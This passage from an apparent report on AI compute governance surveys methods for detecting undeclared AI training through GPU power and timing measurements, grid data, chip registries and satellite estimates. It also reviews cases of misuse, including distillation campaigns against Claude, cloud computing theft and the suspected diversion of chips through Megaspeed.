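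The auditor could instead bring the measuring instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the cables that supply power to a single Nvidia H200. The probe senses the magnetic field around the cables, which varies with the current, and it took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier could sort these recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. Using 256 times fewer readings made little difference, so a cheaper instrument might be enough.

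Gargiulo and Kulp then made another 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so the same training would take roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. The researchers tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected three of the disguises in at least 99 per cent of recordings, but the fourth in only 48 to 88 per cent. Detection rose to at least 98 per cent after they added a rule that checks for the dip in power during the optimizer update. But they wrote this rule knowing which disguise it had to counter, and nobody has yet tried to evade it.

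Gargiulo and Kulp also set up the jobs so that each training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. An auditor measuring a job with longer training steps might need to record for more than five seconds to capture a complete update. The probe would need protection against tampering, and someone would have to install it, probably with inspectors continuously on site.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) looked for a method that would work remotely even if neither the machine nor its owner could be trusted. In their method, an auditor sends the GPU a task and times the answer, which comes late if the GPU is busy with something else. The team did not want to depend on confidential computing, because researchers have repeatedly broken into the sealed areas it relies on.

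Three of their four tests are puzzles that load different parts of the chip. The fourth checks the chip's memory. The auditor fills much of it with random data and then, at unpredictable moments, asks a question that the GPU can answer only by reading this data. If the owner has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a large model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. On an H100 holding 60 gigabytes of test data, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to measure even over a network.

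The method can detect that a GPU is busy or its memory is full, but not whether the GPU is training anything. Monfared and colleagues tested it against language models that were answering requests and did not measure how often it would give a wrong result. It also interferes with honest work, because the puzzles use power and slow down other jobs, and the memory test takes up space that a customer has paid for. The method might suit chips that are supposed to be idle, because any activity on them would be worth investigating.

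### Checking activity against a declaration

The classifiers described so far have to learn what training looks like, including disguised training. Kimpson (2026) tested a method that doesn't need examples of training in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The operator declares what a GPU will do, and the auditor records the current the GPU draws while doing it. Software then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different from the recordings.

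Kimpson used one H200 and a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. He recorded 23.4 hours of current, including honest training and five kinds of disguised training. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, although it had not learned from any of them.

He also ran the software as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when three out of five successive windows looked wrong. He had hidden 188 episodes of training, lasting between five seconds and four minutes, in a day of recordings. The monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the GPU was idle for nearly all of those hours and spent less than half an hour generating text. Kimpson calculates that such a short test can't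 rule out a rate of about six false alarms an hour during text generation.

An alarm from this monitor means only that the GPU is doing something its operator did not declare. When Kimpson ran ordinary non-AI programs that were not in the declaration, the monitor's alarm was on almost the whole time. It also flagged a job that ran every step of training but discarded every update, so the model learned nothing. The auditor would have to ask the operator what had happened, and the explanation might be innocent.

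The method depends on good recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings in one test, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly while the GPU was idle. An auditor would notice that at once, but other faults are more dangerous because nothing appears to be wrong. With one badly assembled set of recordings, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms during declared work. The same can happen if the operator corrupts the recordings. Kimpson therefore recommends that auditors witness the recordings, make them on several different days, and regularly run known training to check that the monitor still reacts. The known training has to resemble declared work about as closely as hidden training would, since a damaged monitor may still catch the obvious cases.

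### How much computing a power meter can miss

Power draw can also roughly indicate how many operations a machine has performed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested how well this works when the operator is trying to hide something.

The difficulty is that operations do not all use the same amount of energy. On an Nvidia A100, the cost of one operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format and partly on the numbers being multiplied. Even when the auditor knew that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the cost could be anywhere between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. If the declared work turns out to be cheap, the operator can spend the energy left over on something else, and the meter will show nothing unusual. The most that could be hidden each second is:

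hidden operations = (declared operations × uncertainty in their energy cost + uncertainty in idle power) ÷ energy cost of a hidden operation

An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If its operator declares work that uses 42 per cent of this capacity, or about 131 trillion operations a second, an uncertainty of 1.09 picojoules per operation amounts to about 143 watts. The chip's idle power is uncertain by another 41 watts, so hidden work could use about 184 watts in total. The lowest energy use Kimpson and colleagues measured was 0.51 picojoules per operation. At that rate, 184 watts could power about 360 trillion operations a second, or 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity. The ratio can exceed 1 because the hidden work could use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast.

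The figure of 1.16 is a theoretical ceiling. It assumes that every condition favours the operator at once, and it is based on the energy used to multiply zeros, which does no useful work. In a demonstration, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41 per cent of the chip's capacity. That is still far too much hidden work for a regulator that wants to know whether a company has crossed a compute threshold.

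The ceiling would be lower if the auditor could rely on more than power readings. Re-running the declared work on the auditor's own chips would reduce it to 0.34, but only if the auditor also knew how fast the operator's chip was running. No deployable method can establish that yet. If the hidden work used at least as much energy as the pieces of a real language model that Kimpson and colleagues measured, the ceiling would be 0.071. It would be 0.059 if the auditor could also assume that the chip had been in use throughout and had not started cold. Power readings could therefore supplement an auditor's other checks on a compute report, but they can't replace them.

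### Why most alarms would be false

An accuracy of 98 per cent sounds good enough for an audit, but undeclared training is probably rare, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose an auditor applies Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to 10,000 workloads. Ten of them are undeclared training runs, and the other 9,990 are not training at all. At the rates measured in June, the classifier would flag:

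10 × 98.9 per cent ≈ 10 training runs

9,990 × 3.06 per cent ≈ 306 other workloads

The auditor would get a list of about 316 workloads, of which about 10 would be real cases, so roughly 97 per cent of the alarms would be false. In the laboratory, 97 per cent of the windows that the classifier flagged really were training. The results differ because training made up more than half of the test material but makes up only one workload in a thousand in this example. If the ten developers used the disguise that was hardest to detect, only about four of them would be on the list, along with the same 306 innocent workloads.

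The calculation treats error rates for 30-second windows as if they applied to whole workloads, which may last for days. The error rate for a whole workload would depend heavily on how the auditor combined the windows. If errors were independent, flagging every workload with at least one suspicious window would catch about 98 per cent of innocent hour-long jobs, which contain 120 windows each, while flagging only those with mostly suspicious windows would catch hardly any. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a job that resembles training in one window will probably still resemble it an hour later. Some innocent jobs would therefore look like training however long the auditor watched, and the published error rates do not show how many.

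Most of the false alarms would come from jobs too small to concern a regulator. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), an analysis of one GPU cluster, users requested a single GPU for 95 per cent of jobs. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) describes two much larger clusters, where over 90 per cent of jobs fitted within one server but used less than 10 per cent of the GPU time. Jobs with at least 256 GPUs used 66 per cent of GPU time on one cluster and 52 per cent on the other. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports that, on a cluster used to develop language models, jobs on 17 or more servers made up 3.3 per cent of jobs but 73.3 per cent of GPU time.

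If the auditor's 10,000 workloads had the same mix, only 330 would run on 17 or more servers. If all ten undeclared training runs were among these, the classifier would wrongly flag about 10 of the other 320, and the list would shrink from 316 workloads to about 20, half of them undeclared training runs.

This is still too simple, because many large jobs are training runs that customers have declared, and the classifier can't tell these from undeclared ones. Suppose that 200 of the 320 are declared training runs. The classifier would recognise about 198 of them as training, and the list would grow to more than 200. The auditor could then cross off every declared run. That would leave the ten undeclared runs and about four false alarms, which is few enough for a small team to investigate.

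Developers could exploit both filters. If the auditor looks only at large jobs, a developer could escape notice by splitting a training run into small pieces. Crossing off declared training helps a developer who admits to training a model but lies about its size, so the auditor would still need to compare those declarations with the bills.

### From one chip to a cluster

The largest machine in any of these experiments was a single server with eight GPUs. On such servers, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training, even when it had not been trained on that disguise. Traffic between the GPUs gives the classifier more information. Rahman and Tajdari expect the same of larger clusters, since a model spread over thousands of chips needs even more communication. But the connections between servers differ from those inside one, and they have not tested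 the classifier on multiple connected servers.

What the classifier learns on some chips seems to carry over to others. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight of their nine GPU models, it was more than 99 per cent accurate on the ninth. It did much worse when trained on only one model. If that model was a consumer GPU, the classifier was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips. Nvidia made all nine models, so the results may not apply to Google's or Huawei's AI chips.

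The experiments also covered a limited range of training, mostly on fixed sets of text or images. The researchers do not list reinforcement learning among their ordinary training jobs, although frontier developers use it heavily. In reinforcement learning, a model typically produces many answers and then learns from the ones that score well, so much of the computing is inference. A classifier that identifies training by its frequent optimizer updates might not recognise it.

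False alarms also add up when an auditor monitors each chip separately. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for one GPU, but at the same rate a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 an hour. An auditor could count only alarms that many chips trigger at once, which would make sense because the chips in a large training run work in step. Nobody has measured how well that would work. An auditor also can't multiply the limits on hidden computing by the number of chips, because the operator decides how to spread declared work among them. Kimpson and colleagues leave the calculation for a whole facility open.

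Fitting a probe to every GPU would take a lot of work, so an auditor might prefer one meter for a rack or a whole building. Such a meter would probably take about ten readings a second, a millionth as many as Gargiulo and Kulp's probe, and it would measure many computing jobs at once. The auditor would have to look for a slower signal than the dip inside a single chip. In large training runs, thousands of GPUs calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain that this rhythm drifts because every step has to wait for the slowest GPU, so software that looks for one fixed frequency can lose track of it.

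## Tests of whether unreported computing can be found

An audit of compute reports can catch companies that report falsely, but it misses those that don't report at all. An operator might run undeclared training inside a data centre the authorities know about, or keep a whole site secret. In late 2026 researchers published a method for detecting each, and so far they have tested both only on simulations and existing records.

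### The rhythm of training in a data centre's power draw

In their October 2026 study, Kimpson and colleagues asked what an inspector could learn from one meter on a data centre's main supply. The inspector would own the meter, so they would not need to trust readings from the operator's equipment.

The signal is the rise and fall in power draw, roughly once a second, during a large training run. The chips draw about 30 per cent less power while they exchange results than while they calculate. Inference has no such steady cycle, because the machines constantly take on new requests and finish old ones.

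To follow a rhythm that drifts, the software cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strong each frequency is in each piece. It then chooses one frequency per piece to get the highest total strength, subtracting a penalty each time the frequency changes. Training scores highly because one strong frequency persists and shifts only slowly. This technique, called Viterbi tracking, comes from sonar and searches for gravitational waves.

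Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated the power readings. To simulate training, they used an existing model from grid-stability research, which takes its settings from published measurements, and added the drift. They had to write their own model of inference and have not checked it against real readings. In each simulated data centre, one large workload had 90 per cent of the peak power and eight small training jobs shared the rest. The software had to work out whether the large workload was training or inference.

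With the alarm set to go off wrongly in 1 per cent of the five-minute periods when the large workload was inference, the software detected every training run with moderate drift and 96 per cent of those with the most drift. A simpler test for one fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23 per cent of those with moderate drift.

The meter would have to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. Ordinary business meters usually log consumption every 15 minutes or every hour, so the inspector would need to install a special one.

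With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute period, an honest data centre would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the scores over a whole day, which produced only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest operation. Most ways of disguising the rhythm failed in the simulations. The most successful one went undetected through a full day of monitoring in 13 per cent of runs, but it nearly doubled the compute that training needed.

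An alarm shows that something in the building is drawing power in a training-like rhythm, but it may not be training. Processing a large batch of documents with a finished model can produce a similar rhythm, and so can the circuits that control a GPU's power. The method will also pick up any small models the operator is allowed to train, and because it can't tell how large a training run is, it can't establish by itself that anyone has crossed a compute threshold. Some data centres may also install batteries to smooth their load for the grid, and these could erase the rhythm before it reached the meter. The inspector would then have to move the meter closer to the chips.

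In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. The October study gives some, but only for simulated data centres. An inspector would have to recalibrate the alarm for each real data centre, using power readings from periods when no training was running there.

### Looking for undeclared sites on the power grid

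Metering known data centres does not help find unknown ones. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether electricity companies' data could reveal training that a developer has spread over many small sites. The smallest site in the study has 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that could stay unregistered under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. With cooling, it would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Parshall concludes that nobody could run such a site unnoticed on a household meter.

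Unreported computing is easier to hide behind a business meter. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, so high consumption alone is weak evidence of a hidden training site. But most businesses use much less electricity at night, and their average load is typically about half their peak. A training site runs around the clock, so its average would be close to its peak. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had an average above 90 per cent of their peak in a typical month.

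If the same share held nationally, fewer than 4,000 of the roughly 490,000 buildings of this size would look suspicious, and inspectors could visit them all. But the sample is mostly university and public buildings, and Parshall gives no figure for buildings that average between 25 and 50 kilowatts, the range that would include a 16-chip site with its own meter.

Electricity companies have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each, and the utility BC Hydro cut theft by more than 80 per cent. One of its methods was to compare the power flowing into each local line with the total on customers' meters. This comparison reveals only power that nobody pays for, and BC Hydro introduced it after theft had already begun to fall. Almost all the cases Parshall collected worldwide involved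 theft or businesses running on household accounts, which gave the utility its own reason to look. A training site that paid its bills would attract no attention unless a regulator asked for a search.

Parshall's screening also fails when a computing site shares a meter with a much larger business. The study assumes that the computing site would go unnoticed if it made up less than 20 per cent of the total load. For 16 chips, that requires a host business that averages at least 128 kilowatts, and the United States has about 235,000 sites of that size.

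Faster measurements might eventually help. Parshall added the recorded power draw of real training jobs to measurements from the California Institute of Technology's electricity network, then tested whether software could find the jobs' rhythm. The paper says that AI wrote the appendices reporting these tests. At the meter of a single building, the software sometimes found the rhythm in every hour of the test. The results depended heavily on how the site was wired, and at the meter for the whole campus, the software did no better than chance at finding some jobs.

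The software was set to allow about one false alarm a day at each meter. The United States has about 200,000 feeder lines, which carry power from local substations to customers. At that rate, metering all of them would produce six million false alarms a month.

### How many sites inspectors would have to visit

Where measurements can't single out a site, inspectors can choose at random. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 sites, or 2 per cent, hide a violation, and that inspectors visit 100. Each visit has a 98 per cent chance of landing on an honest site, so the chance of finding at least one violation is:

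1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87 per cent

The exact figure is about 88 per cent if inspectors never visit a site twice. Both figures assume that inspectors always recognise a violation at a site they visit. If they recognise only half, each visit has a 1 per cent chance of success instead of 2 per cent, and the result falls to 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. The table shows how quickly the odds get worse.

| Share of violations that inspectors recognise | Chance that 100 visits find at least one | Visits needed for a 95 per cent chance |
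|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 87 per cent | About 150 |
| 75 per cent | 78 per cent | About 200 |
| 50 per cent | 63 per cent | About 300 |
| 25 per cent | 39 per cent | About 600 |
| 10 per cent | 18 per cent | More than one visit to every site |

In the last row, visiting all 1,000 sites once would give only an 88 per cent chance of detection. A second round might add less than it would if the visits were independent, because whatever fooled an inspector the first time would probably do so again.

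Random visits are also unlikely to find violations when they are rare. If only one site in 1,000 has a violation, 100 perfect inspections have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Better information helps far more than extra visits. In the original example of 1,000 sites with 20 violators, if electricity data narrowed the search to 200 sites that included all 20, inspectors would need only about 20 visits to have the same chance of finding a violator as with 100 random visits.

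Parshall applies the same reasoning to the 235,000 American sites that could hide 16 chips. The goal is a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one hidden site within two years, which is how long the developer has to finish the run.

| Size of the hidden training run | Sites it would need | Random inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 13 | About 24,100 |
| 10^26 operations | About 130 | About 2,650 |
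| 10^27 operations | About 1,300 | About 270 |

Larger runs are easier to find because they need more sites. Parshall considers most of these numbers manageable, since the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

The table's figures are optimistic because they assume that inspectors know how many chips each site has and therefore how big its host must be. If inspectors don't know this, a run of 10^26 operations requires about 6,700 inspections a year, and one of 10^25 requires about 40,000.

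The table also assumes that inspectors recognise every hidden site they visit and that electricity data reveal every site that makes up at least 20 per cent of its host's load. Parshall tested a simple form of this screening, which looks for a lasting rise in monthly consumption, by adding a training site's load to real meter records. The screening missed 17 to 26 per cent of the sites it should have caught. Inspectors would then have to search smaller businesses as well, roughly doubling the number of visits. If they also recognised only half the hidden sites they visited, the number would double again, to about 10,000 a year for a run of 10^26.

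The two-year limit assumes that a treaty has slowed AI progress. Parshall calculates that at today's pace, any run longer than about four and a half months would be out of date before it finished. This shorter limit should make little difference to the number of inspections needed each year, because the developer would need about five times as many sites to finish in time, and each inspection would be about five times as likely to find one.

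Parshall's estimates also assume that electricity companies supply honest data and that the sites don't generate their own power. Finding one site would expose only 16 chips, and investigators would still have to trace the others from it.

### Counting chips from the factory onwards

Parshall looks for undeclared clusters of 16 or more chips and leaves declared data centres to a separate inspection scheme. The study does not test a chip register, but inspectors would need a list of declared clusters to tell whether one they found was undeclared.

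The chip registry that Heim and colleagues suggested for checking providers would record sales and transfers. A fuller version would track each chip from factory to destruction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no new science. Fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips as of 2023, so a government working with them could record nearly every new chip there. Customs records can already reveal some diverted shipments, because goods bound for a restricted country often pass through unusual intermediaries.

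With the register, officials could compare the number of chips made with the number that owners could account for, to see how many might be in undeclared use. The register would not show where those chips were, so it would complement the searches described above. Some of the missing chips would have broken or been scrapped without anyone recording it. Chips sold before the register began would not appear in it unless their owners declared them.

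The register would have to be extremely accurate to expose a small hidden project. The 130 sites in Parshall's example would hold about 2,100 H100s between them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s. A 1 per cent error in counting its chips would be about seven times the size of the hidden project.

### Estimating capacity from outside

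Large sites are much harder to hide than small ones. According to Parshall, satellites can readily detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, and a single site would need about 32 megawatts to finish a run of 10^27 operations in two years. An auditor can therefore compare what a company reports with what outsiders can see.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group finds data centres and estimates how many chips they hold. Its analysts search news reports, company announcements and satellite images, where data centres can be recognised by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. They use the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from this how much power the computers can use. They check the result against air-quality permits, since companies usually have to declare their diesel generators.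 To estimate the number of chips, they divide the power by the amount that each chip and its supporting equipment need. They often can't see which chips are inside, so they infer the type from estimates of what the owner had recently bought.

In November 2026 Epoch AI used these methods to compare Colossus 2 with Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Horinger had about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

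Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how much inference such a figure requires. Epoch AI judged that the first building was operating in June 2025 because satellite images showed signs of movement on its cooling fans. A second building followed in May 2026, when there were also cars parked outside, and a third in August. Epoch AI estimates that by then the site had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. The estimate assumes that about 76 per cent of the racks were in use, a figure reported for the whole Horinger development area. If Huawei had filled every rack, the total would be about 107,000 H100 equivalents.

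The type of chip matters even more. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1,180 H100 equivalents per megawatt at Colossus 2 but only about 480 at Horinger, whose Huawei chips do less computing for the same power. An analyst who measured Horinger's power correctly but assumed it used the same chips as Colossus 2 would have estimated about 200,000 H100 equivalents, two and a half times Epoch AI's figure.

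The power estimate is uncertain as well. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. For Horinger, that means between about 120 and 240 megawatts, or 58,000 to 113,000 H100 equivalents if everything else is right. Errors are occasionally much larger. At a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, the analysts at first mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building's size. An auditor could use estimates like these to challenge a company that reported only a third of its capacity, but they are too imprecise to challenge one that left out a tenth.

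Epoch AI's current figures put Horinger at 5.5 per cent of Colossus 2. An earlier Epoch AI projection gave Colossus 2 about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, which would make the share about 7 per cent. The difference may reflect new chips at Colossus 2, a revised estimate or both.

A regulator making its own estimates would need skilled image analysts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images.

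Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. It omits many data centres below 100 megawatts, and some larger buildings have no cooling equipment visible to satellites.

Even close study of a building may not show who uses it, because companies often keep their rental agreements secret. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another site in Inner Mongolia, larger than Horinger at 108,000 H100 equivalents, and says only that its chips are "possibly owned and used by ByteDance". An auditor who accurately estimated the site's capacity would still not know which company's compute report to compare it with.

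## Cases in which records of use exposed misuse

No government regularly audits AI computing use yet. AI companies, cloud providers, export-control investigators and journalists found the known cases of misuse, mostly in records kept for other purposes, such as records of payments, log-ins, shipments and loans.

### Misuse that AI companies found themselves

In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese AI companies had been using distillation to copy abilities of its Claude models. Distillation means putting many questions to a strong model and training another model on the answers. Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing this, and it does not sell access to Claude in China. It counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million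 to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so most probably did not stand out by volume. Anthropic found them by looking for links between accounts. Those it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Network addresses connected others, and details recorded with Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the copying was still going on, but its description of the three campaigns gives no starting dates, so outsiders can't tell how long they went unnoticed. Outsiders also can't check who was behind the accounts, because the evidence is in the logs of Anthropic, which competes with all three companies.

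A compute audit would have missed the copying. Anthropic doesn't publish how many operations an exchange takes, but a long one could plausibly take 10^15, assuming 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) and a model that uses 100 billion of its internal numbers for each token. Sixteen million such exchanges would take 1.6 × 10^22 operations. Anthropic has roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents, and about 460 of them could perform that many operations in a day at 40 per cent utilisation.

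The companies' threat reports describe many smaller cases. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent and closing accounts. Google reported in February 2026 that its systems had detected, in real time, a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make its Gemini model reveal its reasoning.

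In each case the company had the requests themselves, which a compute report would leave out. A government audit every six months would probably not have found the misuse sooner. But it could have checked whether AI companies verify who their customers are, since the people behind the copying needed thousands of false identities.

### Stolen computing time

Cloud providers usually discover theft when bills go unpaid. According to US federal prosecutors in New York, Charles Parks of Nebraska used $3.5 million worth of computing from two providers between January and August 2021 to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency. He opened numerous accounts under different names and companies, persuaded the providers to give him more capacity and defer billing, and deflected their questions about unusual use and unpaid bills. He pleaded guilty in December 2024 and received a prison sentence of a year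 and a day in August 2025.

An audit of the providers' identity checks might have stopped Parks earlier. Some of his accounts were in the names of companies he ran, and a check on beneficial owners would have linked them. A compute threshold would not have caught him. At an assumed $2 an hour, $3.5 million would rent 1.75 million H100-hours, or about 2.5 × 10^24 operations at 40 per cent utilisation. That is about a quarter of the European threshold, and Parks split his use between two providers.

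Theft through a real customer's account can last longer. In January 2024 Ukrainian police arrested a man they suspected of mining more than $2 million in cryptocurrency on hijacked cloud accounts since 2021. Europol, the EU's police agency, said a cloud provider had approached it in January 2023 with information about the compromised accounts. If the police are right about when he started, auditors who asked customers to confirm their usage every six months would have had at least two chances to find him before the provider went to Europol.

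Other thieves move too fast for any periodic check. In November 2025, Amazon's automatic monitoring detected a campaign in which intruders used stolen log-in details to start mining cryptocurrency on customers' accounts within ten minutes of getting in. Amazon could recognise the campaign because the same series of unusual commands appeared in several accounts.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that Alice Huang founded in 2023. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect that Megaspeed helped Chinese customers get chips that the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China.

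Megaspeed might have shipped chips to China, which would break US export law, or it might have kept them in Southeast Asia and let Chinese customers use them over the internet. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, an October 2025 investigation, explains that conduct short of smuggling was not necessarily illegal but could become so if Megaspeed was acting for a Chinese company. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, issued a rule that now restricts such remote access.

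The most reliable chronology comes from a joint statement by the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Commerce noticed suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month US agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. According to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, Singapore had begun its own inquiry in February 2025 into suspected false declarations about server purchases.

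The statement does not describe the suspicious activity. Journalists later found several discrepancies that any investigator with the same records could have found. New York Times reporters used shipment records, business registrations and site visits, and found a near-empty office in Singapore and a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur. Two months later Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports with the hardware in its known data centres. According to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported billions of dollars' worth of chips but did not appear to be running nearly as many.

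Bloomberg also found that imports continued after Nvidia's ban. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, trade records show that Megaspeed brought at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, into Malaysia in November 2025. A GB300 performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so at 40 per cent utilisation these chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 66 days.

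Nvidia's own checks do not establish where the hardware is. In November 2025 it said its inventory checks had found everything in place, and a month later it said it had checked further warehouses that held the missing equipment. But two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia told Washington it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment on this to Bloomberg. Nvidia also told US officials that Megaspeed had bought 50,000 fewer chips through Nvidia's hardware partners than it actually had. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* points out that Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors, server makers and other intermediaries, so it often doesn't deal with the final user.

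On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliated firms on its Entity List, so US companies need a licence to sell to them and will usually not get one. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that in the rule the department cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place. No charges against Megaspeed were public as of 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*.

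It is established that Megaspeed bought chips on a very large scale, that two governments investigated it, and that the United States has blacklisted it. The import figures come from trade records that journalists have examined. Megaspeed denies the allegation that it sent chips to China, which remains unproven. Some US officials believe that Huang works for Chinese intelligence, but this is also an allegation. China rejects it, and Singapore has said that its investigation of her is unrelated to espionage. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. In CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), the company says it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. The census could answer the main factual question, although the law firm would be working for Megaspeed.

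### Would regular reports have caught Megaspeed sooner?

Regular reports would probably have given officials the facts sooner. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for sales records until May 2025. If Megaspeed had been filing the six-monthly reports that Heim and Egan proposed, Commerce would already have had the company's own figures for the computing power it supplied, and a chip registry would have listed the chips it bought. Officials could then have seen a gap between purchases and use without waiting for anyone to become suspicious. A truthful report for the second half of 2025 would also have included the 17,544 GB300s, about ten months before Bloomberg wrote about them.

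An auditor would have needed reports from the server makers and the Malaysian customs service as well as from Nvidia and Megaspeed. Nvidia's total was wrong by 50,000 chips, whether or not the error was deliberate, and Megaspeed had an obvious reason to misreport if the allegations are true.

Faster discovery might not have changed the outcome much, though. US agents inspected Megaspeed 17 months before the blacklisting. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026), four departments had wanted the listing for months, but the decision lay with Commerce. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that the department's inquiry stalled after the lawyer intervened. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". Whichever account is right, officials had enough evidence to justify an inspection in mid-2025,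 and a better reporting system would not have made them act on it.

### A loan document and a serial number

In November 2026, reporters found stronger evidence that barred chips had reached China, though not that Megaspeed had sent them. They were investigating because Huang's relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had become a public scandal.

Reuters searched a Chinese central bank registry of equipment that companies have leased or pledged as collateral for loans. It found that companies linked to Alice Huang's family and associates had listed up to 764 AI servers and modules, worth $270 million. The records do not show whether the servers contained barred chips or how they entered China, according to China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026).

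One entry lists 128 servers with eight graphics processors each and a total computing power of "989 PFLOPs", or 989 × 10^15 operations per second. That is about 9.7 × 10^14 for each of the 1,024 chips, very close to the speed of an H100. But the H800, a version with slower connections between chips, has the same speed, and Nvidia could legally sell it to China until October 2023. The figure narrows down the type of chip but doesn't prove that anyone broke the law.

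Bloomberg's more specific evidence came from a loan filing that gave the serial number of a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 of Nvidia's most powerful chips. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack, which was at a Shanghai data centre with links to Huang, as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). Reporters looked up the serial number in a public warranty database, which led them to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center*).

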